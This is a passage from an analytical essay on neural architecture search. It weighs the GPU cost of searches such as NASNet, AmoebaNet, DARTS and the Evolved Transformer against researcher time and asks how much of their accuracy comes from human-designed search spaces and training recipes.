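Zoph and Le's controller learned from the scores, so the average quality of its proposals improved as the search went on. This can work only if one network's score helps predict the scores of others, as it does in NAS-Bench-101. Ying and colleagues changed networks one operation or one connection at a time and found that accuracy stayed correlated with that of the starting network for about six changes. More than a third of the search space lies within six changes of a top design, so a program that follows small improvements has a fair chance of reaching one.

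Even slow learning makes a large difference to the calculation. Zoph and Le let the networks grow by two layers every 1,600 trials, which divides a search of 12,800 trials into eight stages. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller's average proposal improves by a quarter of a standard deviation from each stage to the next. By the last stage, the average is 1.75 standard deviations higher than at the start, and the best of that stage's 1,600 networks is about 5.1 standard deviations above the original mean. A blind search would need nearly 4 million trials to do as well. With this rate of learning, the 12,800 trials in the earlier example offset an expert advantage of 2.6 standard deviations instead of 1.4.

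The figure of a quarter is invented, but Zoph and Le's controller did find better cells than random search. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the gap on CIFAR-10 was more than one percentage point for the same number of trials. The example favours the controller in one respect, because it keeps the spread constant. A controller that increasingly repeats the same choices produces less varied networks, and the best of a less varied batch is closer to the batch's average.

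People also learn between trials, and they may get more chances to do so than a parallel search does. Someone who trains a hundred networks one after another can revise the design 99 times. The CIFAR-10 search trained 800 networks at once, so its 12,800 trials amounted to about 16 waves. Running trials in parallel saves time, but the proposals in each wave can't use results that aren't in yet.

The controller also started from scratch on every new problem. Dean told the founders that his team still trained a separate controller for each problem and that one controller should learn from many. It could then start a new problem with a sensible guess, such as lots of convolutions and about 12 layers. That would give the program something like an expert's experience, which is also what lets later research agents use fewer trials.

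### A score that needs no person

Replacing an expert's judgement with many trials assumes that a computer can tell which of two networks is better. Dean's ScaledML slides list "a numeric metric to measure and optimize" first among the keys to success, ahead of a clean way to connect the learning program to the system it is meant to improve. According to Hart's record of the talk, Dean contrasted automatic feedback with the usual routine, in which someone runs 50 experiments and has to study the results before choosing the next ones. At that rate, a person would have to review results 256 times in a search of 12,800 trials. If each review took a working day, the search would occupy an expert for about a year, in which time she could have designed the network herself.

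Running many trials works best when the score is exactly what the user wants. Dean's group used the same kind of learning program to decide which parts of a large neural network should run on which chip. The reward was the measured time per training step, which needs no interpretation. According to the slides, the program's arrangement for one image-recognition network ran 19.7 percent faster than a human expert's.

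Noise in the score can undo most of the advantage of a long search. If the networks' true quality is normally distributed, as before, and random measurement error is as large as the real differences between networks, then on average half the lead of the network with the highest measured score is luck. The winner of 12,800 trials is then really only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, which an accurate score would have reached in about 210 trials.

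CIFAR-10 was a fortunate place to start because a search could safely rely on validation accuracy. Ying and colleagues found that validation and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.999 across their architectures after full training. That correlation covers everything from failed networks to the best ones, however, so it is weaker evidence that validation accuracy can rank the top few dozen. Shorter training also made the scores noisier.

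Many design problems have no single score until somebody defines one. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, discusses computer chip layout, where engineers care about area, timing and wire length. A learning program needs one number that combines all three. Someone still has to decide how to weight them, for example how much extra area a faster chip is worth, and that depends on what the chip is for. If the weights are wrong, more trials will only find a layout that scores better on the wrong measure. Dean counted it as an advantage that engineers could change the weights and rerun the search, which is true as long as they can recognise a bad result.

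### Trials short enough to repeat

Dean's other condition was that trials be quick. His 2017 slides roughly outline how waiting for results affects research. Experiments that take minutes or hours allow interactive work, and those that take one to four days are tolerable if researchers run many at once. When experiments take one to four weeks, researchers run only the most valuable ones and progress stalls. His advice for anything over a month was "Don't even try".

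The computation a search needs grows in proportion to the computation each trial needs. If a trial takes one GPU an hour, 700 GPUs can run 12,000 trials in about 17 hours. Radosavovic and colleagues reported that training a standard network on ImageNet takes about 192 GPU-hours, and 12,000 trials of that size would take the same 700 GPUs nearly five months. Dean said that training a translation model for one pair of languages took hundreds of GPUs a week and covered only a sixth of the available data. Even if each trial used just 100 GPUs for a week, 12,000 trials would take the 700 GPUs 33 years.

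Searches usually save computation by running the trials on a smaller problem, in the hope that the ranking carries over to the full one. Waymo (2019), the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, did this to find networks that interpret readings from its cars' laser scanners. It scored about 10,000 architectures on a simplified task, which took two weeks on a cluster of Google's own chips. The full task would have taken more than a year. Some of the networks it found had an 8 to 10 percent lower error rate than the previous ones at the same speed, and others were 20 to 30 percent faster at the same quality. Dean also wanted to stop trials that were obviously failing, as a person watching the training would. But many good designs perform poorly on small problems or early in training, and either shortcut will discard them without anyone noticing.

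## GPU-days priced in researcher time

A count of trials can't settle whether a search is worth running, because a trial may take a minute or a week. Money gives a common measure. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour and employers pay researchers by the year, so it is possible to work out how much researcher time the same money would have bought:

break-even researcher-days = GPU-days × 24 × price per GPU-hour ÷ daily cost of a researcher

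At $1 per GPU-hour and $1,740 per researcher-day, for example, 1,000 GPU-days cost $24,000, or about 14 researcher-days. A search of that size saves money if it saves more researcher time than that.

### The two prices

The figure of $1,740 a day is the midpoint of the annual pay that HR Dive reported for AI specialists in 2017, $300,000 to $500,000, divided by 230 working days. Employers also pay for offices, taxes and recruitment, so the true cost was higher, but many people who designed networks earned far less. For a university whose graduate students cost a tenth as much, every break-even time is ten times as long, and computation has to be far cheaper to be worth using in their place.

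*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gives cloud prices for the P100, a data-centre GPU of the period. It rented for $0.43 an hour if the cloud company could take it back at any moment, and $1.46 if it couldn't. The same chip probably cost more in 2017, but some of the early searches ran on the K40, an older and slower GPU that should have rented for less, so the two errors partly cancel.

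Owning the machines is cheaper still if they stay busy. Strubell and colleagues price a server with eight consumer GPUs at about $20,000. Over three years of continuous use, the hardware costs about 10 cents per GPU-hour, and their electricity figures add about 4 cents. The total, about 14 cents, is a third of the lowest cloud price.

### What the searches used

The 2017 search that produced NASNet ran for about four days on 450 or 500 GPUs (versions of the paper differ). In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate of those with one random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest network in the population. It produced AmoebaNet after training 20,000 networks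 over about seven days on 450 K40 GPUs.

Two methods from the same year needed only one GPU each: ENAS, from *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), and *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018). The table prices GPU time for all of these searches at $0.43 to $1.46 per hour and researcher time at $1,740 per eight-hour day.

| Search | GPUs and time | GPU-days | Cloud price | Break-even researcher time |
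|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search, according to Dean | 12,000 one-hour trials, or 700 GPUs for a weekend | 500–1,400 | $5,000–49,000 | 3–28 days |
| First search, according to Pham and colleagues | 800 for 21–28 days | 16,800–22,400 | $173,000–785,000 | 100–451 days |
| NASNet | 450–500 for 3–4 days | 1,350–2,000 | $14,000–70,000 | 8–40 days |
| AmoebaNet | 450 for about 7 days | 3,150 | $33,000–110,000 | 19–63 days |
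| DARTS | 1 for 1.5–4 days | 1.5–4 | $15–140 | 4–39 minutes |
| ENAS | 1 for 7–11.5 hours | 0.3–0.5 | $3–17 | 1–5 minutes |

The last column grows by a third if the researcher is paid $300,000 a year and shrinks by a fifth at $500,000. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the first two rows, which describe the same search.

The usual figure for that search, 22,400, comes from a footnote in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, the paper that introduced NASNet. The footnote gives the unit as "GPU-hours", but 800 GPUs running for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days, or 537,600 GPU-hours. The footnote repeats the mistake for NASNet, listing 500 GPUs running for four days as "2,000 GPU-hours".

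The first search very probably took something like 20,000 GPU-days, although the printed figure is 22,400 GPU-hours. That figure equals 933 GPU-days, which is within the range that Dean's account implies, but the other evidence is against it. The first version of the NASNet paper describes the improvement as going from four weeks to four days. Pham and colleagues, who include both Zoph and Le, list the first search at 21 to 28 days, and they correctly convert NASNet's 450 GPUs over three to four days into 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours. MIT Technology Review's "multiple weeks" also fits.

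Dean's account is then too low by a factor of at least 12, and only part of the gap has an obvious explanation. The larger total is equivalent to 42 GPU-hours for each of 12,800 networks. Dean said each network took an hour, but earlier in the same talk he said "a few hours", and 700 GPUs running for 48 hours would give each of 12,000 networks 2.8 hours. If the larger total covers all three versions of the search that Zoph and Le describe, and each version trained 12,800 networks, the average falls to 14 hours, which is still five times 2.8. Dean may have been describing a later and faster run, or Zoph and Le's total may include restarts and the tuning that followed the search. Neither explanation is confirmed in the published accounts.

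The GPU time used by the most famous architecture search was worth between 3 and 451 days of a researcher's time, with the upper end much more likely. The search gave Google an image network that tied with a human design. The better result, the language cell, isn't in the table because that search ran on 400 CPUs instead of GPUs. Liu and colleagues estimate that it took about 10,000 CPU-days.

The amount of computation in a GPU-day also depends on the GPU. NASNet cut the search from 22,400 GPU-days to 2,000, an elevenfold saving, but some of that saving came from using P100s, which are faster than the K40s used in the first search.

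### Costs on both sides of the ledger

The formula counts only computation for the search and only labour for the researcher, but researchers use GPUs too, sometimes in very large amounts. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analysing the grammar of sentences, which won a best-paper award in 2018. Over 172 days the team ran 4,789 training jobs, averaging 52 hours each and using 9,998 GPU-days in total. That is nearly twice what the NASNet and AmoebaNet searches used together, and it would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 in the cloud.

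One prize-winning project isn't typical, but it shows that a fair comparison should count only the GPU time a search needs beyond what people would have used anyway, and that this difference can be negative. The two methods also overlapped, since the team's jobs included 123 small grid searches, in which a program tries every combination of a few settings.

People also have to build and run the search. If Zoph and Le each spent six months on theirs, which is only a guess, their time would have cost about $400,000, roughly the middle of the range for the cost of the machines. A customer avoids most of this expense by using a method that another group has already developed and published.

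Some searches also fail. In the second version of Zoph and Le's CIFAR-10 search, the controller also chose the strides, and the best network had an error of 6.01 percent, worse than the first version's 5.50 percent. Only the third version came close to the human designs. If a search costs C and succeeds with probability p, repeating it until it works costs C/p on average, which is three times C if one search in three succeeds.

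The AmoebaNet row similarly leaves out some of the computation. Its 3,150 GPU-days cover one run, but Real and colleagues ran the evolutionary search five times and chose the network with the best validation accuracy as AmoebaNet-A. Those five runs used 15,750 GPU-days, worth 93 to 317 researcher-days. They also ran the older controller five times and random search five times, and tried 13 settings for the two learning methods beforehand. Most of that extra work was done to compare methods, and a customer could skip it.

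Final training matters less than it first seems, because a human design needs it too, but it can take much longer than a short search. Liu and colleagues needed a day to pick the best of four candidates and 1.5 days to train the winner on CIFAR-10. Training it on ImageNet took 12 days, three times as long as the search.

The cost of running a search on a company's own GPUs depends mostly on what else they could be doing. If they would otherwise sit idle, the search costs only electricity, and at 4 cents per GPU-hour 22,400 GPU-days come to about $22,000, or 13 researcher-days. If other researchers are waiting for the GPUs, the real cost is the work they can't do, which has no list price and may well be higher than the cloud price. A start-up that had to rent the GPUs for the first search would have paid several hundred thousand dollars for a result that only tied with expert design.

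### The Evolved Transformer

For a while, the best-known estimate of how much computation an architecture search needs was about 19 times too high. In 2019 David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang of Google published a search for a better Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, using translation as the test task. The search trained 15,000 networks for a total of 979 million steps, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. It stopped more than 13,000 at the first checkpoint because they were doing badly. Without stopping networks early, it would have needed 3.6 billion steps.

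To estimate the energy and money needed for results like this, Strubell and colleagues multiplied the 979 million steps by the published time per step for a large Transformer on eight P100s. This gave 274,120 hours on all eight GPUs, or about 91,000 GPU-days. They estimated the price at $943,000 to $3.2 million and the emissions at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes, fuel included.

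Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the networks in the search were much smaller than the estimate assumed. So's team had used the base-size Transformer, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.33, and batches one eighth as large, which cut it by another factor of eight. Together these reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 4,900 GPU-days. The cost at the same cloud prices falls to between $51,000 and $172,000, and the emissions fall to 15 tonnes.

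Patterson and colleagues then lowered the emissions estimate again, to 3.2 tonnes, because the search had actually run on Google's own TPU chips in an efficient data centre. Their full correction, a factor of 88, combines both steps. Only the first step, a factor of 18.7, applies to the price in GPU time, so dividing the $3.2 million by 88 would understate that price.

Most of Patterson's group, which wrote the correction, worked at Google, and the group included Dean and all three of the people who had run the search. They had access to the records, but they also had an interest in a low number. Still, the factor of 18.7 follows from settings in the original publication, though the group concedes that the details were scattered over several subsections. Google's records also closely match a second estimate by Strubell and colleagues, for a TPU. That estimate was 32,623 hours, or 1,359 TPU-days,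 and the records show 200 TPUs running for 6.8 days, or 1,360 TPU-days. Strubell and colleagues priced it at $44,000 to $147,000, equivalent to 25 to 84 researcher-days, and listed it in their table one row below the $3.2 million.

The search's value was open to question even at the lower price. Strubell and colleagues noted that it had raised the record on a standard translation test by just 0.1 points. Patterson and colleagues answered that the benefit was a network that used 25 percent less energy than the large Transformer to reach the same accuracy and could be reused at Google without a new search.

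### Dividing the cost by the number of uses

If a search takes S TPU-days and each use of its result saves s TPU-days, the search recovers its compute after S/s uses. For the Evolved Transformer, this number varies greatly with the size of the training run. In Patterson's measurements, training the plain Transformer for translation took eight TPUs 0.81 days, and training the evolved one took 0.62 days. Each run therefore saves about 1.5 TPU-days, and it would take about 900 runs to recover the 1,360 TPU-days spent on the search.

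Using a searched architecture in a single large model can avoid more emissions than the search caused. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights that took 1,024 newer TPUs 30 days to train. Patterson and colleagues calculate that this reuse avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had caused. That figure looks generous. It implies that a plain Transformer would have emitted 50 percent more, but the measured difference in energy on translation was about a third. If the difference were a third for Meena too, the saving would be 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

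A later Google search found a better network with a similar amount of compute. *Primer* (2021), named after that network, reports that the search used about 1,146 TPU-days. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that Primer matched the original Transformer's quality 4.2 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for the Evolved Transformer. If that speed-up holds, a developer who would otherwise spend 1,500 TPU-days training a plain Transformer saves about as much compute in one run as the whole search used. Training T5, a large Google language model from 2019, took more than 10,000 TPU-days.

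Smaller users can share a search too, if its owner publishes the result. According to Patterson and colleagues, by 2021 programmers had made more than 4,000 copies on GitHub of the code for EfficientNet and its relatives, which are image networks found by a search. Some of those copies may never have been used, but if 4,000 people had split the cost of the first search at its highest price, each share would have been less than the cost of an hour of a researcher's time.

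This arithmetic favours Thomas's proposal that a few researchers run searches and everybody else adapts the results. Under Dean's plan, each organisation would pay the full cost of its own search. That could only become affordable if searches became very cheap, which happened in 2018.

### A thousand times cheaper

The compute-heavy searches trained each network from scratch, recorded its accuracy and discarded its weights. In ENAS, Pham and colleagues kept the weights and put every operation that any candidate might use into one large network. Each candidate is a path through this network, and candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights.

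The search alternates between two phases. In the first, the program goes through the training images once, drawing candidates from the controller and adjusting the shared weights along each candidate's path. In the second, it holds the shared weights fixed and trains the controller, scoring each proposed candidate based on its accuracy on a small batch of validation images. Scoring a candidate this way takes a fraction of a second of computation instead of hours. At the end, the program scores a handful of candidates once more and trains only the best one from scratch.

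DARTS removes the controller as well. In place of a choice between, say, a convolution and a skip connection, Liu and colleagues use a weighted mixture of all the options:

mixture(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

Here o(x) is the output of operation o on input x, and αₒ is an adjustable number that sets the operation's share of the mixture. Because the shares vary smoothly, the program can calculate how a small change in each α would alter the loss, which was impossible when every choice was all or nothing. The program alternates between adjusting the network's weights on the training pictures and adjusting the α's on the validation pictures, then keeps the operations with the largest shares.

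ENAS and DARTS gave up little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ENAS found a network with 3.54 percent error, against 3.41 percent for NASNet, a difference of 13 images out of 10,000 and well within chance. With cutout, a training technique that blanks out part of each image, DARTS averaged 2.76 percent, compared with 2.65 percent for NASNet and 2.55 percent for the best AmoebaNet. Random search came within about half a percentage point of DARTS using the same four GPU-days, so some of the accuracy came from the search space, which people had designed.

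Pham and colleagues, including Dean, describe ENAS as using 1,000 times less computation than standard architecture search. Thomas pointed out that a month after the paper appeared, Dean was on stage recommending 100 times more computation, which she thought inconsistent with the paper.

The factors of 1,000 and 100 aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares a new search with an old one and the second compares a search with what a human expert does. A search that needs less computation makes it easier to replace the expert, and Dean had expected since 2017 that better algorithms would reduce the computation tenfold. DARTS and NASNet fall near the two ends of his ScaledML range, which runs from 5 to 1,000 times the computation of one training run. Searching, selecting and training with DARTS takes 6.5 GPU-days, about 4 times the 1.5 GPU-days for the final training alone. NASNet's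 2,000 GPU-days are about 1,300 times that same 1.5.

But Thomas was right that the slogan had stopped describing the field. By June 2018 a developer with one GPU and a week could get most of what 500 GPUs had given Google the year before, without anything like a hundredfold increase in computation. Expert work had replaced computation, because researchers noticed that the old method discarded the weights it had trained for each candidate network. If ENAS had taken five researchers six months each at Google's rates, their time would have cost about $1 million, as much as 14 searches of NASNet's size at the full cloud price, so the expert work would have been cheaper for anyone planning more searches than that.

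### The same sum at current prices

Computation per dollar has improved a great deal since then. Patterson and colleagues report that the Evolved Transformer search took 2.91 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and their TPUs sustained about 25 trillion a second. The estimate here uses round figures, assuming that a current data-centre GPU sustains 200 trillion a second on the same job and rents for $3 an hour, and that a researcher now costs $800,000 a year, twice the 2017 midpoint. The search would then need 168 GPU-days and cost about $12,100, or 3.5 researcher-days, compared with 25 to 84 at the earlier prices.

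On these assumptions, a GPU-day still costs about 2 percent as much as a researcher-day, as it did at the full cloud price in 2019. GPU rent and researcher salary have both roughly doubled, so the whole gain comes from the GPU doing more work in a day. If small networks keep the GPU only a quarter as busy, the search costs as much as 14 researcher-days.

Google now quotes $12,680 for a customer's search, which is close to the lower figure. That would pay a researcher for 7 days at the 2017 midpoint, or 3.6 days at twice that salary. If the search did save six months of engineering time, about 115 working days, the customer would pay about $110 in computation per day saved, plus the wages of the in-house team.

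## The expert work that search left in place

Google's customers need that in-house team because a search can choose only among the options people give it. Somebody has to list the operations, decide how they may fit together, choose how to train each candidate and pick the task used to score it. Tests from 2019 suggest that these decisions often affected final accuracy more than the search did.

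### What people decided

Listing the filter sizes was a small part of the human work in the first CIFAR-10 search. Zoph and Le trained the child networks with settings taken from DenseNet's designers. In the third version of the search, they allowed pooling layers, which shrink the picture by summarising neighbouring values, at layers 13 and 24. They also made each of the controller's 13 layer choices stand for a block of three layers and gave the controller smaller filter counts to pick from. These changes to the search space reduced the error from 5.50 percent in the first version to 4.47 percent. After the search, they ran a grid search over the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and three other training settings.

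The language search also borrowed from a human design, the LSTM, which carries a memory variable from one word to the next. Zoph and Le built the same kind of variable into every candidate cell. The exact list of functions seems to have mattered less. When they added maximum and sine to the list and searched again, the result was roughly as good, and the best cell didn't use sine.

People made even more of the design decisions in NASNet. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* presents the search space as its main contribution and calls the overall layout "manually predetermined". The network is a stack of copies of two small networks, called cells. The normal cell keeps its input's height and width, and the reduction cell halves them. The controller designs only the inside of each cell, in five steps. At each step it picks two earlier outputs, an operation to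 apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The idea of stacking copies of a module came from human designs such as Inception and ResNet, and people chose the 13 available operations because published networks often used them.

| Decision | First CIFAR-10 search | NASNet |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on offer | People | People, from the literature |
| Connections | Controller | Controller inside a cell, people outside it |
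| Depth | People, on a fixed schedule | People, by number of cells |
| Number of filters | Controller, from four options; people added 40 per layer later | People |
| Training recipe | People, following DenseNet | People, including a new technique |
| Score | People: CIFAR-10 accuracy after 50 epochs | People: CIFAR-10 accuracy after 20 epochs |

When Synced asked Le which parts still needed people, he named the search space, which had to be small because computation was limited. He conceded that "certain elements of prior knowledge go into the search space", called this less than ideal and said he wanted to make the job less manual.

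His explanation makes designing the search space part of the exchange between computation and expertise. A NASNet controller picks an operation 20 times, ten for each cell. If an expert cuts the list from 13 operations to 7, the number of possible combinations falls by a factor of (13/7)²⁰, or about 240,000. This helps only if the six discarded operations weren't needed, which takes expertise to judge.

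### From trivial networks to expert parts

Google's first large evolutionary search, in 2017, tried to do without expert help. *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (Real, 2018) describes how it began with a thousand identical networks that had no layers between input and output. At each step, the program picked two networks at random, discarded the less accurate one and replaced it with a slightly altered copy of the other. The alterations had to be small. If a single one could have inserted a complete Inception-ResNet, a strong human design, the researchers would have supplied the solution themselves.

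The process produced networks with accuracy comparable to hand-designed ones of the time, with no expert input once it was running. But Real acknowledged that much expert knowledge had gone into the building blocks, including convolutions, and compared the process to building a house from high-quality bricks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a similar objection about convolution in 2019.

Google's researchers had first tried to "sit back" and let evolution design the networks, but they deliberately took part in the successor search, which produced AmoebaNet. They supplied sophisticated building blocks and good starting conditions, and they adopted NASNet's fixed stack of cells, which ruled out large mistakes. Real compared such mistakes to putting the wall above the roof. The search set records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The experts' contributions can't explain all of the improvement, because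 Google also used more computation and changed the rule for discarding networks.

### Testing the search against chance

Replacing a search algorithm with random choice is a simple way to find out what the algorithm contributes. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it, from random search, which draws many, scores them all and keeps the best. If random search does as well as a controller, the controller's learning added nothing, although the many trials may have helped. If a single random draw does as well, the trials added nothing either.

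Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search only on the language task. Across up to 25,000 networks, the controller's best cell beat random search's best, and its top 5 and top 15 cells were also better on average. In NASNet's space, the controller beat random search again, but by a smaller margin. The NASNet researchers took the smaller margin as a sign that their space was well constructed.

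Later methods faced weaker tests. ENAS's creators compared it with one random architecture, and the random baseline for DARTS tried 8 architectures on language and 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave chance a better opportunity, using the DARTS search space and about as much computation as DARTS. They tried two versions:

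1. Random search with early stopping trains each randomly drawn architecture for one epoch, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. It got through more than 300 architectures on language and more than 700 on images.
2. Random search with weight sharing trains one large network, as ENAS does, but draws the paths through it at random instead of asking a controller. It then uses the shared weights to score random candidates, 2,000 of them in each language trial, and trains the best from scratch.

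| Method, DARTS search space | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, average |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search, weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random baseline published with DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29% |

On images, DARTS classifies 7 to 9 more pictures correctly out of 10,000 than the better random method. On language, Li and Talwalkar's random search does slightly better, but probably by luck, since its perplexity rose to 56.5 when they repeated it with different random seeds. They had also adjusted how the shared weights were trained until the results were competitive, so their random search contained some expert work. More importantly, the old baselines had made the advantage of DARTS look several times bigger than it was. Such claims were hard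 to check at the time. Of 12 papers with new search methods at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2018, Li and Talwalkar found none that they could reproduce exactly.

Their comparison also changes the meaning of the strongest result from 2016. The language cell that Zoph and Le's search found had reached a perplexity of 62.4, which was 6.1 points better than the best LSTM network of the day. By 2019 an ordinary LSTM with less than half as many weights had reached 57.3, an improvement of 11.2 points over that earlier LSTM, thanks to better training that included DropConnect, a technique that randomly removes connections. Better training of the old cell therefore helped more than replacing it had, though the searched cell might also have improved with the same training.

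### The training recipe

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used the tougher baseline, a plain random draw. They took eight search methods, most of them relatives of DARTS, and five image datasets. For each pair they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same search space, all with the method's own training recipe. They then calculated

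relative improvement = 100 × (A_method − A_random) / A_random

where each A is an average accuracy. In 13 of the 40 cases the result is negative, so that the search did worse than blind choice. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. Several that did well on CIFAR-10 did badly elsewhere, possibly because their inventors had tuned them on CIFAR-10. None of the methods' inventors had reported how long that tuning took.

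The largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then varied only the training of eight random DARTS architectures, and accuracy rose by more than 3 points from the simplest recipe to the fullest. The full recipe trained for 1,500 epochs instead of 600, blanked out or altered parts of the images, and added more filters. The best of the eight architectures reached 98.15 percent with this recipe, a quarter of a point below the record.

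Not all of those 3 points came from training methods that people designed. Extra filters change the network as well as its training, and Le and other Google researchers had used a search program to find AutoAugment, a set of picture alterations. But NASNet's own results also suggest that human-designed training methods matter. Cutout, one such method, lowered the error of a small NASNet from 3.41 to 2.65 percent. Without cutout, the largest NASNet had an error of 2.97 percent, higher than the 2.86 percent of the hand-designed Shake-Shake network. With cutout on both, NASNet had the lower error, at 2.40 percent to Shake-Shake's 2.56.

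Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space in full. Accuracy averaged 97.03 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 12,800 random picks would be only about 0.9 points above the average. Some of the spread was noise. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.48 (Kendall's tau), which means about a quarter of all pairs changed order between the two runs.

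Even the choice of operations made little difference. Replacing the usual list with a deliberately inferior one changed average accuracy by just 0.18 points. The hand-designed frame around the operations, including the number of cells, had a larger effect. It also affected the score that a search relies on. Searches commonly save time by testing candidates in a short stack of cells, then using the winner in a taller stack. In a test with 32 architectures, that change shifted the rank of some by as many as 18 places.

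### Who gets the credit

By 2019, a network drawn at random from this space had an error of about 3 percent, lower than the 3.65 percent that Zoph and Le's 2016 search reached after 12,800 trials and some 20,000 GPU-days. Because no search chose the random network, its accuracy came from people, who had designed a space with hardly any bad networks in it and had learned to train networks better.

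A strong random baseline is therefore evidence more about the space than about the algorithm. When nearly every architecture in a space is good, even a perfect algorithm can improve little on a random choice. The small space of NAS-Bench-101 leaves more room for improvement, since random search fell half a point short there in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*. But anyone who claims that a search replaced an expert should credit the search only with its gain over a random draw from the same space. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured that gain at 0.69 points at most.

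People who build search tools can reasonably reply that, although designing a good search space takes expert work, a few experts can do it once and everybody else can use the result. If a space takes 200 researcher-days to design and a hundred groups use it, each group's share is two days. Something like this happened with NASNet's cells. The survey *Neural Architecture Search (2018)* lists seven later projects that used a space of this kind, and Google's researchers reused NASNet's cell for object detection as well as for ImageNet. Earlier searches may also have influenced the design of later spaces, since NASNet's best cell made heavy use of separable convolutions, which are among the few operations that DARTS offers.

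In *New York Times chat about architecture search and meta-learning*, Negrinho, a developer of search tools, expected experts to stop bothering with small design decisions and work at a higher level. He didn't expect the tools to replace researchers, because an expert, he wrote, always has to formulate the learning problem, including what data to learn from and how to use them.

Reuse has limits, though, because a search space designed for pictures doesn't serve speech or text. Another survey, *Neural Architecture Search (2023)*, mentions separate spaces that researchers designed for each. NASNet's space contains about 10³⁵ architectures, but according to the survey, searches confined to cells have trouble finding anything very new. The reply also supports Thomas's proposal more than Dean's, since a company that can download a good network from a well-designed space has little reason to run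 its own search.

### Starting from arithmetic

Le acted on his complaint about prior knowledge with three other Google researchers in AutoML-Zero, which searched for a complete learning program, including the method for adjusting the weights, using only mathematics below the level of calculus. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoML-Zero* that carefully composed search spaces had created a new burden for researchers and undermined the aim of saving their time.

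A candidate program has three parts. Setup gives the variables their starting values, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn changes the variables after the program receives the correct answer. Each part is a list of instructions drawn from 65 operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. These operations include no layers or derivatives. Evolution begins with empty programs and inserts, deletes or changes instructions at random.

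In one experiment, evolution had to find a program that could learn to imitate small neural networks with random weights. It found a two-layer network and backpropagation, the standard calculation of how each weight affects the loss. The search did not start entirely from scratch, because the researchers allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the number of instructions in each part of the program in advance.

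The main experiments removed those restrictions. The programs had to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as cats and frogs, on simplified versions of the pictures. In 13 of 20 experiments, evolution found a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes it hadn't been tested on during the search. On full pictures, the best program was right 84.06 percent of the time, compared with 82.22 for the two-layer network and 77.65 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. In that program, evolution had rediscovered several known techniques. One of them amounted to averaging the weights during training, and removing it lowered accuracy by 4.11 points.

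Each of these experiments used 10,000 processor cores for five days, or 50,000 core-days. If all 20 ran at full scale, they used a million core-days. The programs were quick to test because the tasks were tiny. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each core, one experiment could test between 9 and 43 trillion programs.

Despite all that computation, the result was decades behind human designs. Krizhevsky reports that an early convolutional network got 82 percent right with ten classes, whereas the best evolved program got 84 percent with two, where guessing gives 50. Running the search longer couldn't have closed the gap, because the programs' language couldn't express a convolution. Human choices therefore still limited the search. Real and colleagues point out that processing one example at a time also ruled out techniques that work on batches. People had to clean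 up the evolved code by hand, work out what it did and repair settings that failed on larger pictures.

The experiment gives a rough idea of how many trials human priors save. Even on the easy task of fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. For harder tasks, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹². Random search is impractical at those odds. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

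### Designing the space by hand

In the same month, a group at Facebook went in the opposite direction and had people design the search space itself. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) began with a loose family of image networks called AnyNet. Each network has four stages with four settings each: the number of blocks, their width (how many filters they have) and two details of their construction. These 16 settings allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ networks.

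The researchers drew 500 networks at random from this family, trained each for ten epochs on ImageNet and plotted the distribution of their errors. Then they looked for a rule that would simplify the family without making the distribution worse.

1. They made all four stages share the same two construction details. The distribution hardly changed, so six of the 16 choices had been unnecessary.
2. They noticed that good networks grew wider from stage to stage, and required this. The errors fell substantially.
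3. They required the number of blocks to grow as well, and the errors fell again.
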